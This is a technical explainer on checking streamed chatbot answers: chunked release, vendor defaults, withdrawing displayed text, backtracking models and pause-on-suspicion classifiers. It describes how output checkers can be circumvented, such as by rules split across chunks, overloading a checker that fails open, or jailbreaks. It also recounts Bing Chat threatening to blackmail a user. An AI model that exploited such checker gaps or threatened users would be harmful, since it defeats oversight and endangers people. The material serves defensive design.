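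A full hold lengthens a reasoning model's wait by a much smaller proportion than a fast model's. People tend to judge differences in time relative to the total wait, a regularity known as Weber's law. Tan and Nov explain that a small overrun therefore stands out more after a short wait than after a long one. Tan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The share of participants who noticed a delay rose by 40 percentage points between two and nine seconds but by only 15 between nine and 20, and thoughtfulness ratings stopped rising after nine.

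Later seconds still matter, because the longest waits on compar:IA were the ones that reduced follow-up questions. A user who has already waited a minute may be running out of patience. But even there, the average effect of each extra second was small. The follow-up rate fell by 2.7 points between the second-slowest group, with a median wait of 55 seconds, and the slowest, with a median of 111. That is roughly one fewer follow-up question per 2,000 conversations for each extra second.

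### Whether progress indicators help

A progress indicator can change how a wait feels, though not always for the better. Tan and Nov interrupted 425 people for 10, 30 or 60 seconds while they were counting objects in pictures. The waiting screen showed the seconds remaining, the seconds elapsed or no timer at all. Participants without a timer rated the wait as longer than those with a countdown did, at 4.06 against 3.70 on a seven-point scale. But the countdown group reported more frustration than the group that saw elapsed time, at 30.7 against 24.1 on a 100-point scale. The type of display did not significantly affect how well people did when they returned to the task.

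A chatbot can rarely show an accurate countdown, since nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. It can instead show the time elapsed or what it is doing. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." increased trust. Chen and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Ryan Buell and Michael Norton had people use simulated travel and dating websites. Users valued the service more when it displayed its searches as they waited. The display helped at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, but people still tended to value the service less as the wait grew.

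Reasoning models have a display of this kind built in if the app shows their reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants interpreted a chatbot's visible thinking time as effort, and those whose chatbot offered expert advice described more trust in it. But the model writes the visible reasoning too, so an operator who streams it while holding back the answer exposes the user to unchecked output unless a checker also reads the reasoning. A fixed message such as "Checking the answer" avoids this problem and gives the user the real reason for the delay, whereas Tan and colleagues warn that pauses staged to look like thought can make people overestimate a system's competence.

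## Releasing text in checked pieces

A message such as "Checking the answer" explains a long wait, but chunked release removes most of it. The operator's server runs a short loop, in which *c* is again the number of new tokens in a chunk and *o* is the number of earlier tokens the checker rereads for context:

1. Collect tokens from the model until there are *c* new ones.
2. Put the last *o* tokens of the preceding text in front of them.
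3. Send the combined text to the checker.
4. If it passes, send the new tokens to the user. If it fails, withhold them and end the answer, or replace the offending words.
5. Empty the buffer and go back to step 1.
6. When the model stops writing, check whatever is left in the buffer and release or withhold it in the same way.

Step 3 must come before step 4. Frost (2026) points out in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* that a checker can find every forbidden pattern and still be useless if the program has already forwarded the chunk that completes the pattern.

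Step 6 is easy to forget. An 850-token answer fills four 200-token chunks and leaves 50 tokens over, which without this step would go out unchecked or never appear. An answer shorter than one chunk goes straight to step 6.

AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API with long-context inputs and streaming outputs* (2024) contains code for a loop of this kind. The program gathers up to 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, sends them to Bedrock's checker and stops reading the model's output if the checker blocks them. When the checker finds nothing wrong, it returns no text, as AWS documents elsewhere, so the program has to release the copy it kept. AWS recommends carrying over context from one batch to the next, but its simplified sample code doesn't do this, so a developer who copies it will have each batch checked in isolation.

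### Why each check needs some earlier text

Frost tests a checker with harmless rules that stand in for a company's private ones. One rule blocks any answer that contains both "color" and "shape".

Suppose a rule forbids using both "color" and "shape" in an answer, and the model writes "Choose any color you like. Then draw a shape." If the first chunk ends after "like", a checker that reads each chunk alone finds only one of the words in each and passes both, so the user receives an answer that breaks the rule. If the second check also covers the last few words of the first chunk, the checker finds both words and the program withholds the second sentence, but the first is already on the screen.

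An overlap of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is too short if the first chunk continues for another 60 words after "color", because the second check won't include that word. Frost shows that for some rules no fixed overlap is enough, because there can always be more text in between. The checker can instead record that "color" has occurred. This takes little memory and makes rereading unnecessary, but it works only for rules that a programmer can write as exact patterns, so Frost's checker can't recognise a paraphrase.

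A chunk can also end in the middle of a word. "Color" may turn into "colors", which the rule doesn't cover. Frost's checker provisionally treats a word at the end of a chunk as complete and corrects itself when the next letter arrives, but it doesn't wait for that letter before blocking. If a chunk ends with "color shape", the checker withholds it, even if the next letter would have been an "s" and "color shapes" would have passed in a single chunk. The division into chunks can therefore affect the decision, although Frost writes that the design prevents this.

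### What the products do by default

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, releases text in chunks by default. According to Microsoft's guide *Content streaming*, the service buffers each chunk, runs the filter, and then returns the text or blocks it with an error. The filter is made up of several classifiers that Microsoft runs on both the prompt and the answer. Microsoft recommends this mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for apps that can't remove text after showing it. The guide doesn't give the buffer size, so customers can't calculate the delay in advance.

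Bedrock's default synchronous mode works similarly. AWS says it has "better accuracy" than the mode that sends text immediately, because the checker scans every chunk before the user receives it. This means the verdicts arrive in time to be useful, but they aren't necessarily more accurate.

In Bedrock's agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps, the checker runs every 50 characters by default (about 12 tokens, or nine words), according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). AWS illustrates the setting with an interval of three characters, which divides "Hello, I am an Agent" into "Hel", "lo, ", "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt". The interval matters only if the developer has turned on streaming for the agent's final answer, which is off by default.

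By default, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks output in chunks of 200 tokens, with the previous 50 tokens included as context, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, of which only 201 to 400 are new. But the defaults don't hold anything back, because the `stream_first` setting, which sends text to the user before it is checked, is on unless the developer turns it off. NVIDIA's "safety-first" example turns it off and uses chunks of 300 tokens with 75 of context. The "low-latency" example leaves it on and uses chunks of 50 tokens with 20 of context.

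NVIDIA's two descriptions of stream_first conflict. *Stream Smarter and Safer* says that tokens go to the user as the model generates them. The diagram on the configuration page shows the program filling the buffer, sending the chunk, and then checking it. If the diagram is right, the user waits for 200 tokens either way, and turning stream_first off delays the first words only by the length of the check, which is 0.15 seconds in the worked example. A developer should measure the delay before giving up the protection of checking text before it is sent.

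Companies can also buy chunked release as part of a gateway, a server between their apps and the models they rent. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* describes a gateway add-on that collects a chosen number of tokens, 50 in Kong's example, and sends them to Bedrock's checker. The add-on checks only prompts by default, so the developer must switch on checking for answers. F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes a full hold instead. When an app connects to a model through F5's platform, the platform collects the complete answer and returns it in one block, even if the app asked for a stream.

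| Product | New text per check | Earlier text added | Default order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | not specified | not specified | check, then release |
| Bedrock, synchronous mode | one or more pieces of the response | not specified | check, then release |
| Bedrock agents | 50 characters | not specified | check, then release |
| NeMo Guardrails | 200 tokens | 50 tokens | release, then check |
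| F5 | the whole answer | none needed | check, then release |

### Where to cut and how often

Fixed-length pieces make the delay predictable but can end mid-phrase, so AWS advises developers not to split words or sentences. Guardrails AI's *Streaming*, the manual for an open-source checking library, describes a default that waits for a complete sentence. A 20-word sentence is about 27 tokens, so at the worked example's speed the first sentence would appear after about one second. The checker then judges a complete statement, but if it reads only that sentence, it would still miss the violation of the rule about "color" and "shape", which spans two sentences.

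The program also has to detect where a sentence ends. Yu and colleagues cut at punctuation marks, which produced chunks averaging only about 10 tokens in their timing test. A table or a block of code may run for hundreds of tokens without a full stop, so a program that waits for one also needs a maximum chunk length.

Checking text in short chunks can be expensive and can interrupt answers. Amazon charges for Bedrock's checker in units of 1,000 characters, so a 600-character chunk costs as much as a 1,000-character one. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 programmers whose coding assistants each write functions of about 5,000 characters. AWS here applies the default interval of 50 characters to ordinary model calls as well as agents, so each function needs 100 checks. When everyone starts work at once, the service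 refuses some requests and the assistants stall mid-answer.

AWS puts the load at 1,500 checks a second, but every model would have to write 1,250 tokens in one second to reach that. At 80 tokens a second, the 15 assistants would cause about 96 checks a second. AWS suggests checking every 1,000 characters instead, which reduces the number of checks to a twentieth. In the worked example, the first text would then appear after about 3.8 seconds instead of 0.8.

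For code, AWS prefers to skip most checks while the model is writing and to examine the finished program before a tool saves or runs it. This protects the company's systems, where unfinished code does nothing, but it doesn't stop a person reading the code as it streams from seeing, for instance, somebody else's password.

### Rereading everything or only the new part

A checker can avoid missing split violations by rereading the entire answer each time a new chunk arrives. Guardrails AI's library used to do this. Chen (2024) explains in *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* that when chunks A, B and C arrived, the library checked A, then AB, then ABC. The checker always had the full context, but the company found this slow and expensive because most of the work went into rechecking text that had already passed.

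If the answer has *L* tokens and each chunk has *c*, the checker reads the following number of tokens in total:

tokens read = L × (L/c + 1) ÷ 2

For the 800-token answer in the worked example, the three methods compare as follows.

| What each check covers | Tokens read, chunks of 200 | Tokens read, chunks of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 800 | 800 |
| New text and the 50 tokens before it | 950 | 1,550 |
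| Everything so far | 2,000 | 6,800 |

Doubling the answer's length doubles the reading for a checker that reads only new text. A checker that rereads all the text so far after every 50 tokens has to read 26,400 tokens, almost four times as many as for the shorter answer.

In the rewritten library, each check specifies how much context it needs. A check for personal data may need only a sentence, while a check for politeness may need more because sarcasm is hard to detect in a single sentence. Each check collects text until it has enough, then evaluates it. Chen reports that this greatly reduced the delay but gives no measurements.

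Frost measured the difference for pattern matching on a text of 16,384 characters. With chunks of eight characters, rescanning everything took 770 milliseconds in total, while the checker that kept a record took 38. With chunks of 512 characters, or about 128 tokens, rescanning was faster, at 12 milliseconds against 29, because the standard search software is efficient. An operator who only searches for fixed patterns therefore has little reason to avoid rescanning at the chunk sizes NVIDIA recommends.

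Rereading takes longer when the checker is itself a language model, because such checkers spend more time on each token. *From Judgment to Interference* criticises the way ordinary checkers repeatedly process the same text as an answer grows, and presents a checker that processes only the newest token at each step.

Rereading can still add little delay if answers are short and the model keeps writing during the checks. Yu and colleagues' checker examines the whole answer so far at the end of every sentence and takes 36 milliseconds on average. They replayed answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. The checks added 576 milliseconds in total when the model paused for each one, but only 36 when it kept writing, because only the last check caused any delay. This held at speeds up to 160 tokens a second. At 320, the model finished each chunk slightly before the checker had finished the previous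 one, and the added delay rose to about 103 milliseconds.

### Masking a phrase or ending the answer

When a chunk fails, the program can withhold it and end the answer. Bedrock then shows a message the customer wrote in advance, and NeMo sends an error. On Azure, the customer still pays for the tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. The user keeps the beginning of the answer but loses the rest, which is a serious loss if the flag was a false alarm.

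If the violation is a name or a number, the program can mask it and continue. AWS demonstrates this by asking a model to name three prominent chief executives and then explain what a bank is. The checker replaces each name with "{NAME}" and lets the explanation of banking through. But the surrounding text may still identify a person, as it does here, where the checker leaves "CEO of Apple Inc." next to the first placeholder. Masking is even less suited to instructions for making a weapon, where no single phrase contains the harm.

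A program can mask text only before sending it, which is presumably why AWS doesn't support masking in the mode that sends text immediately. Chunk boundaries also make masking harder. Guardrails AI's *Handling Fix Results for Streaming in Guardrails* gives the example of turning "John lives in San Francisco" into "<PERSON> lives in <LOCATION>". If one chunk ends with "San" and the next begins with "Francisco", overlapping context lets the checker recognise the city, but only after the program has sent "San". The program could prevent this by holding back the last few words of each chunk until the next check.

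Several corrections to the same text can also conflict. Guardrails AI's library passes corrected text from one check to the next when it isn't streaming, but it can't do this with streamed text because the checks need different amounts of context. Instead, each check corrects the original separately, and the library merges the results. In the company's example, one check replaces the names of a person and a place with placeholders, another changes capital letters to lower case, and the merged sentence contains both changes. The library has to wait until every check has enough text, so a politeness check that needs a paragraph would also delay masking a name. Guardrails AI warns that merging can produce unexpected results when two checks replace overlapping words.

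### When the checker doesn't respond

A checker can crash, become overloaded or take too long. The operator has to decide in advance whether the program should then send the text unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed). Failing open keeps the chatbot running, but it lets anyone who can overload the checker get unchecked text.

API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway called AISIX. By default, if Bedrock is down, the gateway blocks any output that hasn't been checked. The developer can limit how long the gateway waits for a verdict, with 2,000 milliseconds used in one example, or let it wait indefinitely.

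A two-second limit is noticeable on the first chunk, when the user has nothing to read. With 200-token chunks, the reader in the worked example has about 35 seconds of unread text when the second chunk is ready. The program could retry a failed check more than a dozen times before the reader runs out of text.

Retries matter more when chunks are short, because each answer then needs more checks, and any of them can fail. If one check in a thousand fails and there are no retries, about 0.4 percent of answers that need four checks would be cut off. At Bedrock's 50-character interval, the same answers would need 64 checks, and about 6 percent would be cut off.

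Another weakness of checkers that keep a record of earlier text is that if the server running the check fails mid-answer, its replacement doesn't have the record. Frost's system handles this by having the new server reread the answer from the beginning under the same rules. The system also needs a separate record for every answer, or a word in one customer's conversation could trigger a block in another's.

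### What a passed chunk doesn't guarantee

Microsoft describes text in Azure's default mode as "fully vetted" before the user receives it. The filter has examined each chunk, but without seeing what the model had yet to write. A list of chemicals may look like part of a gardening guide until the next paragraph explains how to combine them. Frost promises only that the program withholds the first chunk that makes a violation recognisable, and notes that the program can't recall the harmless-looking text it has already released.

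If a later piece fails the check, the harm done by the pieces already released depends on the kind of violation. If the rule forbids naming a patient together with a diagnosis, withholding whichever comes second prevents the disclosure. But the first half of a dangerous procedure may be useful to someone who already knows or can guess the rest.

Smaller chunks let more text reach the user before the purpose of an answer is clear. If it becomes clear at token 590, the user has already received 400 tokens with 200-token chunks, 550 with 50-token chunks, and none under a full hold. Giving the checker earlier text as context doesn't help, because the missing information comes later.

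### Smoothing the bursts and using the time

In the worked example, with 200-token chunks, 150 words appear at once every 2.5 seconds. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* addresses complaints about such bursts on Azure. It suggests switching to Microsoft's immediate mode or adding a function that spreads the words out.

AI SDK's *smoothStream* documents that function, which collects incoming text and passes it on one word or line at a time. By default it waits 10 milliseconds between words, which is 6,000 words a minute, the fastest speed Zhou and colleagues tested. At that speed, a 150-word chunk takes 1.5 seconds to appear, followed by a one-second gap. Waiting about 17 milliseconds between words would close the gap, but the last word would appear after 13.15 seconds instead of 10.65. Smoothing can't shorten the wait for the first chunk. The default method of splitting text into words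 also works poorly for languages that don't put spaces between them, such as Chinese and Japanese, so AI SDK recommends a different way of finding word boundaries for those languages.

Where the smoothing happens affects privacy. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing, which may let an eavesdropper guess what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested this attack and found that sending tokens in groups of five obscures individual tokens but offers only modest protection. For one OpenAI model, the attack's score fell from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Chunks of 200 tokens would give an eavesdropper far fewer messages to study, but only if the app splits them into words on the user's device rather than the server doing so before sending them.

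Releasing text more slowly can also give the checker more time. In the worked example, the first chunk passes its check after 3.15 seconds, and a check of the complete answer would finish after 10.65 seconds. If the server releases the text at the average reading speed of 5.3 tokens a second, about 40 tokens have gone out when the full check finishes, and the server can still withhold the other 760. At 600 words a minute, the speed that Zhou and colleagues' participants found most comfortable, about 100 tokens have gone out. Once the whole answer has passed, the server can send the rest immediately. The user sees the first words as early as with ordinary chunked release, and the final check covers nearly all the text before it leaves the server. The operator pays for the additional check, and readers who want to skip ahead have to wait a few seconds.

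This works only if the unread text stays on the server. *Andes* keeps it on the user's device, because a server with limited memory needs to finish with each request quickly. But most of that memory holds the model's calculations, which the server can discard once the answer is complete. A few thousand characters of finished text take up almost no space.

The method helps less when the model is slow. Command A generates 18 tokens a second, so the complete answer passes its check after 45 seconds. By then, a display running at reading speed has already released about 180 tokens.

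## Showing text at once and withdrawing it later

A stream-first server forwards each token to the app immediately and gives the checker a copy. When a check fails, the server has already sent everything the model has written, whereas a server that releases text at reading speed can still withhold most of the answer. In the worked example, the stop signal reaches the app after 3.15 seconds, when 212 tokens are already on the user's device. The app can then delete the whole answer or only the flagged part, cover the text, add a warning, or leave the text as it is.

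### Azure's Asynchronous Filter

Azure OpenAI offers this method, called Asynchronous Filter, as an alternative to its buffered default. Zarfati (2023) announced in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* that it would soon enter public preview. Microsoft at first limited it to customers it had allowed to modify their filters, but has since opened it to all customers.

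According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the app receives text first and the filter's verdicts on it later, in separate annotation messages. When the answer ends, another message gives the reason, which is "content_filter" if the filter stopped it.

Each annotation uses three numbers to show which text it covers. All three count characters from the beginning of the prompt:

- The *start offset* is where the text covered by the verdict begins.
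- The *end offset* is where that text ends.
- The *check offset* is the point up to which the filter has finished its work. It never moves backwards, and every later annotation ends beyond it.

The start and end offsets are coarse, so they mark a stretch of text rather than the exact offending words. They are also easy to misread, because they count the prompt as well as the answer. In one of Microsoft's published logs, the user asks "What is color?", which has 14 characters, but the first annotation on the answer starts at 44. In another, the question has 33 characters and the first annotation starts at 65. The 30 or so extra characters are presumably formatting that the service adds to the prompt. An app that subtracted only the length of the question would delete text about 30 characters too far along, so it is safer to treat the first start offset as the beginning of the answer.

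### Ninety seconds of a song in three seconds

A user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the model streams them token by token. An annotation then rates the text safe on hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The next message covers the same stretch of text but reports a match from the filter for protected material, which recognises known texts such as lyrics and articles, and the stream stops.

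Both messages have a start offset of 65 and an end offset of 1,056, so the length of the flagged span is

1,056 − 65 = 991 characters

or roughly 190 words. A model that writes 80 tokens a second produces that much in about three seconds. The user may have received slightly more, because the model can keep writing while the filter works, and the published log leaves out most of the text messages.

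Microsoft promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violating content, or about 250 tokens. The 212 tokens that the exposure formula gives for the worked example are just within that limit. The promise can only apply to violations that the filter recognises. Microsoft also doesn't specify whether the count starts where a violation begins or where it becomes recognisable, which matters if an answer turns dangerous gradually.

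An app also shouldn't treat a "safe" annotation as clearance, because a later annotation can flag the same text. In this log, the first annotation passed lyrics that the next one flagged. The check offset is more reliable. It was still at 65 in both messages, so the filter had not finished checking any of the song. An app that displayed text only up to the check offset would have shown none of the lyrics, although they would still have reached the user's device.

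But the check offset may never reach the end of the answer. In the log for "What is color?", the last annotation has a check offset of 506 and an end offset of 571, and then the stream closes. By Microsoft's definition, the filter never finished checking the last 65 characters. An app that waited for the check offset to reach the end before enabling its copy button would never enable it for this answer. The last annotation also arrives after the message that the answer is complete, so an app that stops reading the stream at that point will miss the final filter result.

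A reply may raise no alarm because the filter didn't run. If the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without filtering and adds an error to the reply. Microsoft documents this for requests without streaming and advises developers to check for the error.

### Redaction and copyright cover

Azure stops the stream but leaves the app to handle text already displayed. Microsoft strongly recommends that developers read the annotations and add their own safeguards, such as redacting the flagged text. Microsoft says in its troubleshooting advice that the filter is "working as designed" when forbidden content appears briefly before being flagged, and that developers who need immediate filtering should consider the default mode.

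Choosing the faster mode may also have legal consequences. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over the model's output. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes this conditional on the customer putting required safeguards in place. Material that the Asynchronous Filter flags as protected only after the app has shown it, such as the "Hey Jude" answer, may not be covered. Even if the app deletes the lyrics at once, the company running it may have to deal with a claim from the publisher without Microsoft's help.

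### What Bedrock and NeMo leave to the developer

Amazon Bedrock's asynchronous mode, which the developer has to turn on, also sends each piece of the answer as soon as it is available and applies the developer's policies in the background. Once it finds a violation, it blocks the pieces that follow. AWS warns that this mode can't mask sensitive information, so a phone number that a customer-service chatbot writes may already be on the user's device. The app can hide the number there but can't ensure that nobody has a copy.

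In NeMo Guardrails, the `stream_first` setting leaves even more work to the app. The error message in NVIDIA's example names the check that blocked the text and includes the code "content_blocked", but gives no offsets. With the default settings, the app can narrow the cause only to something in the last 250 tokens, or to their combination. The simplest response is to delete the whole answer.

The error message arrives through the same channel as the answer, and the sample program in NVIDIA's configuration guide prints everything it receives. If a developer copied it unchanged, the violating text would stay on the screen, followed directly by the raw error message, including its brackets and field names.

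### Answers that vanished in public

In February 2023, early testers of Microsoft's Bing Chat saw messages disappear. Townhall's *The Democrats' Empty Threats of Oppression* (2023) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who had asked the chatbot what it would do to satisfy its "shadow self". It answered that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or steal nuclear access codes. Roose wrote that immediately after the chatbot typed this, a safety filter appeared to delete the message and replace it with a generic error message.

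The philosopher Seth Lazar had a similar experience that month. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, the chatbot told Lazar it could blackmail, threaten, hack, expose and ruin him, then deleted its messages. Another report in the database gives the replacement text, in which the chatbot apologised for not knowing how to discuss "this topic" and suggested looking it up on bing.com. Lazar had captured the exchange and posted it on Twitter.

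Users saw the same behaviour in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad. Fortune (2025) asked it about the history of Tiananmen Square. It began to describe the massacre, then deleted the answer and wrote, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, it wrote several paragraphs on human rights violations, then deleted and replaced them in the same way. The German broadcaster DW asked about Taiwan and received a balanced summary of the island's status, but the summary disappeared within seconds.

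Bing's filter removed threats and DeepSeek's enforced Chinese political censorship, but both chatbots showed text to the user before removing it.

The best measurements are of Chinese chatbots. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in March 2025. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to choose 80 politically sensitive questions, and wrote each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They put all 240 versions to each chatbot five times, for 1,200 attempts per service, and recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the server sent to the computer.

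Some services blocked the question itself, and some stopped after searching the web. The table covers the cases where the service had already begun sending an answer.

| Service | Share of all blocks that came after the answer had started | What happened to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 79% | The server sent all of it, but the app displayed only a part, sometimes one or two words |
| DeepSeek | 62% | An error message replaced it; the device had usually received almost all of it |
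| Kimi | 53% | An error message replaced it; the device had received a smaller part |
| Qwen | 26% | An error message replaced it; the device had usually received almost all of it |
| Doubao | 11% | It broke off, and a stock refusal appeared |

Baidu-Chat cut off 396 of its 1,200 answers in this way, and Kimi cut off 203. These rates are high because the researchers picked questions likely to trigger the filters. The services have since changed.

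One of Qwen's blocked answers was to the question "Who is the leader of China?" The server sent two complete sentences naming Xi Jinping and describing his position, but the screen ended up showing a connection error and a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

The services were more consistent in blocking questions than in blocking answers. In 349 cases, a service blocked the answer to a particular version of a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of those cases. The model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts to the wording, so a user who asks the same question twice may get a full answer once and see the other answer withdrawn.

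Not every alarm led to a deletion. After some sensitive conversations, Baidu-Chat left the answer on the screen and suggested changing the subject. Qwen sometimes displayed a brief warning above an unaltered answer. Leaving the answer in place suits borderline cases, since the only effect of a false alarm is that the user sees a puzzling message.

### How users react

There seems to be little research on how people react when an answer disappears in front of them. The closest evidence concerns a chatbot that corrects itself. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew gave participants false information. Drew later corrected the mistake for one group, while others learned of it from a web page or an expert.

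Participants in the self-correction group described Drew as more honest for admitting the error, and one wrote that they hadn't lost any trust. In the other two groups, people described lasting damage. One participant felt that having bonded with Drew made the misinformation worse.

Drew's users learned what had been wrong, whereas Bing and DeepSeek users got stock messages with no explanation. Telling users what was removed and why may therefore keep more of their trust than changing the subject. But this is a guess, because violating a policy is different from making a factual error. The user who asked about Taiwan had no reason to think the answer was wrong, and an honest explanation of the rule might have annoyed them more than the deletion did.

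False alarms are harder on users under this method than under a full hold. When a full hold blocks a harmless answer, the user may assume that the chatbot can't help, but a user who has read half the answer before it disappears knows what they have lost. The app can reduce the harm by hiding the text instead of deleting it, then restoring it if a closer check finds nothing wrong.

### What withdrawal cannot undo

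Roose could describe the deleted message because he had read it, and DW printed the answer on Taiwan that DeepSeek's chatbot had removed. Both needed only a few seconds and a reason to remember the text, with no technical skill required.

Users can preserve the exact words of a withdrawn answer by recording the screen. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* describes a screen recording that a Reddit user made of a DeepSeek answer before it disappeared. Once users know that a chatbot deletes messages, they can record their screens routinely, and the app cannot stop them from filming the screen with a second phone.

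Text that the user never saw may also be on their computer. Ablove and colleagues found that the traffic from DeepSeek and Qwen contained nearly complete answers. When a service blocked an answer after a web search, the traffic also contained the links it had found, an average of 27 per question for Kimi. The researchers decrypted the traffic in their own browser, without breaking into anything.

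Speech can't be withdrawn, but the user receives fewer words before the answer is stopped. In the worked example, the stop signal arrives at 3.15 seconds. A voice assistant that starts speaking after half a second, at about 150 words a minute, has said only six or seven words by then. If it discards the rest immediately, the listener never hears the other 150 words. The app has to stop the audio as well as the text, or the assistant will keep reading aloud an answer no longer on the screen.

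Other programs may hold copies too. A chatbot's output can pass through a translation service, a log or a tool that acts on each line, and each needs its own instruction to stop or delete. The saved conversation is easy to overlook. Strands Agents' *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, part of the documentation for an AI agent toolkit, advises developers who handle sensitive content to save the session after each message, so that redactions reach the stored copy immediately.

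The app must also remove withdrawn text from the conversation history it sends to the model with the user's next message. Otherwise, the model will receive the deleted answer and may repeat it. A user could trigger this by writing "go on".

### When a glimpse does little harm

None of this matters much if the text was fairly harmless. A shop's chatbot that recommends a competitor embarrasses the shop but doesn't harm the reader. People also read much more slowly than the model writes, so a quick deletion will usually remove a crude second paragraph before the reader reaches it. Microsoft suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants, where operators can often tolerate a sentence that should have been blocked.

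The argument works for harm that depends on reading a passage at length, but not for short secrets. A phone number or a patient's name takes a second to read, and a reader watching the newest text will see it as it appears. A single line about a method of suicide could also harm someone in crisis, even if it is later withdrawn.

Deleting text also draws attention to it. A reader who would have skimmed a paragraph may wonder what it said once it disappears, and the deletions became part of the story in the press reports on Bing and DeepSeek. An operator who expects to withdraw text often should therefore count this attention as a drawback, even when the text is mild.

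### Models that take back their own text

In the systems described so far, a separate checker flags problems. Researchers have also trained models to detect when their own answers are going wrong and start again. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trained a model to write a special token, meaning "discard everything so far", when its partial answer is unsafe, and then to write a safe answer from scratch. The software removes the rejected text from the final output, but that text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

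In 2023, Cundy and Ermon proposed a backspace token that deleted one preceding token and could occur any number of times. The 2024 method allows only one restart, which makes it easier to combine with the usual ways of training chatbots. One restart seems to be enough for safety, because the answers that followed it were almost always safe.

Starting over discards the good part of an answer when only one sentence is bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) therefore has the model write one token that gives the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to go back. The model then continues from that point.

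Training a model to do this can make its ordinary answers worse. The 2026 paper tested the training data recipe of BSAFE, a 2025 method that also edits answers instead of refusing. The model trained this way won 28.2 percent of comparisons with a standard model on general chat questions and lost 71.8 percent, with Google's Gemini 2.0 as the judge.

An advantage of backtracking over a stopped stream is that the user gets an answer instead of an error message. But backtracking doesn't remove text already on the screen. Suppose the model in the example writes 240 tokens, discards them and then writes a safe answer of 800. If the server streams everything, the user watches 180 words appear over three seconds and then vanish, so the app must be able to withdraw text, as in any other stream-first system. If the server waits for the complete answer, the user sees nothing for 13.5 seconds.

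The more precise method allows a compromise. The server can always hold back the newest *b* tokens and release each token only when *b* more have followed it or the answer has ended. The first words then appear at

first display = t + b/g

With *b* set to 50, this is 0.5 + 50/80, or about 1.1 seconds. The model can go back by up to 50 tokens without the user noticing, and the last word appears as soon as the model has written it. If the model goes back further, the app has to withdraw the difference, which is 30 tokens when the model removes 80. No fixed value of *b* works for a model that restarts from the beginning, since it may do so after 20 tokens or after 700.

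A model also takes back only what it classifies as unsafe. If a jailbreak causes the model to treat a harmful request as legitimate, it is unlikely to write the special token, so the operator still needs a separate checker to catch the answer.

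## Pausing the stream only when something looks suspicious

Careful checkers are slow, and fast ones tend to make more mistakes, so pausing on suspicion uses both. A fast classifier checks every answer as it streams, and a slower checker examines only the answers it flags.

OpenAI introduced a system of this kind in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fast, low-cost Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the design and the company's tests of the models' risks.

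### From alarm to verdict

The system works in four steps:

1. While Sol or Terra writes, classifiers read the model's internal activity, looking for patterns that suggest harmful content is on the way.
2. If they find such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check examines the content. OpenAI passes worrying conversations to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which entry in a catalogue of threats, if any, an answer matches.
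4. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, streaming resumes.

The classifiers look for content the model may be about to write, so they can raise an alarm before any of it appears on the screen. Internal patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one.

Luna doesn't have this system. On Sol and Terra, OpenAI uses it for "higher risk use cases", a phrase it doesn't define. The safeguards cover biological and chemical threats and cyberattacks, so the pause wouldn't stop a chatbot from revealing a customer's phone number.

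OpenAI also scans every conversation with all three models for the same two subjects. A fast classifier flags messages on those subjects, and the safety reasoner checks only the flagged messages and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the answer keeps streaming while the reasoner runs, so Luna's users may be getting a system closer to stream-first.

Pausing the stream matters because the reasoner is slow. If it took three seconds (OpenAI gives no figure) and ran alongside the stream without a pause, the model in the worked example would release another 80 × 3 = 240 tokens, or 180 words, before the verdict. With a pause, the user waits those three seconds instead of seeing the extra text before it is checked. The user still keeps any text shown before the alarm, since OpenAI describes blocking the answer but not withdrawing what is already displayed.

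### What a pause costs

Let *p* be the share of answers that pause and *k₂* the time the closer check takes. If 2 percent of answers pause for three seconds each, then

average added delay = p × k₂ = 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 seconds

Pausing only when something looks suspicious delays answers by an average of 0.06 seconds, and a flagged answer by three seconds. In the worked example, holding back the full answer delays its first words by 10.15 seconds, and checking it in 200-token chunks delays them by 2.65 seconds. The formula assumes that the fast classifier adds no delay and that no answer pauses twice.

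Both input values are made up, because OpenAI has not published how long its pauses last or how often they happen. OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* predicts only that the API's safeguards will affect a small portion of traffic.

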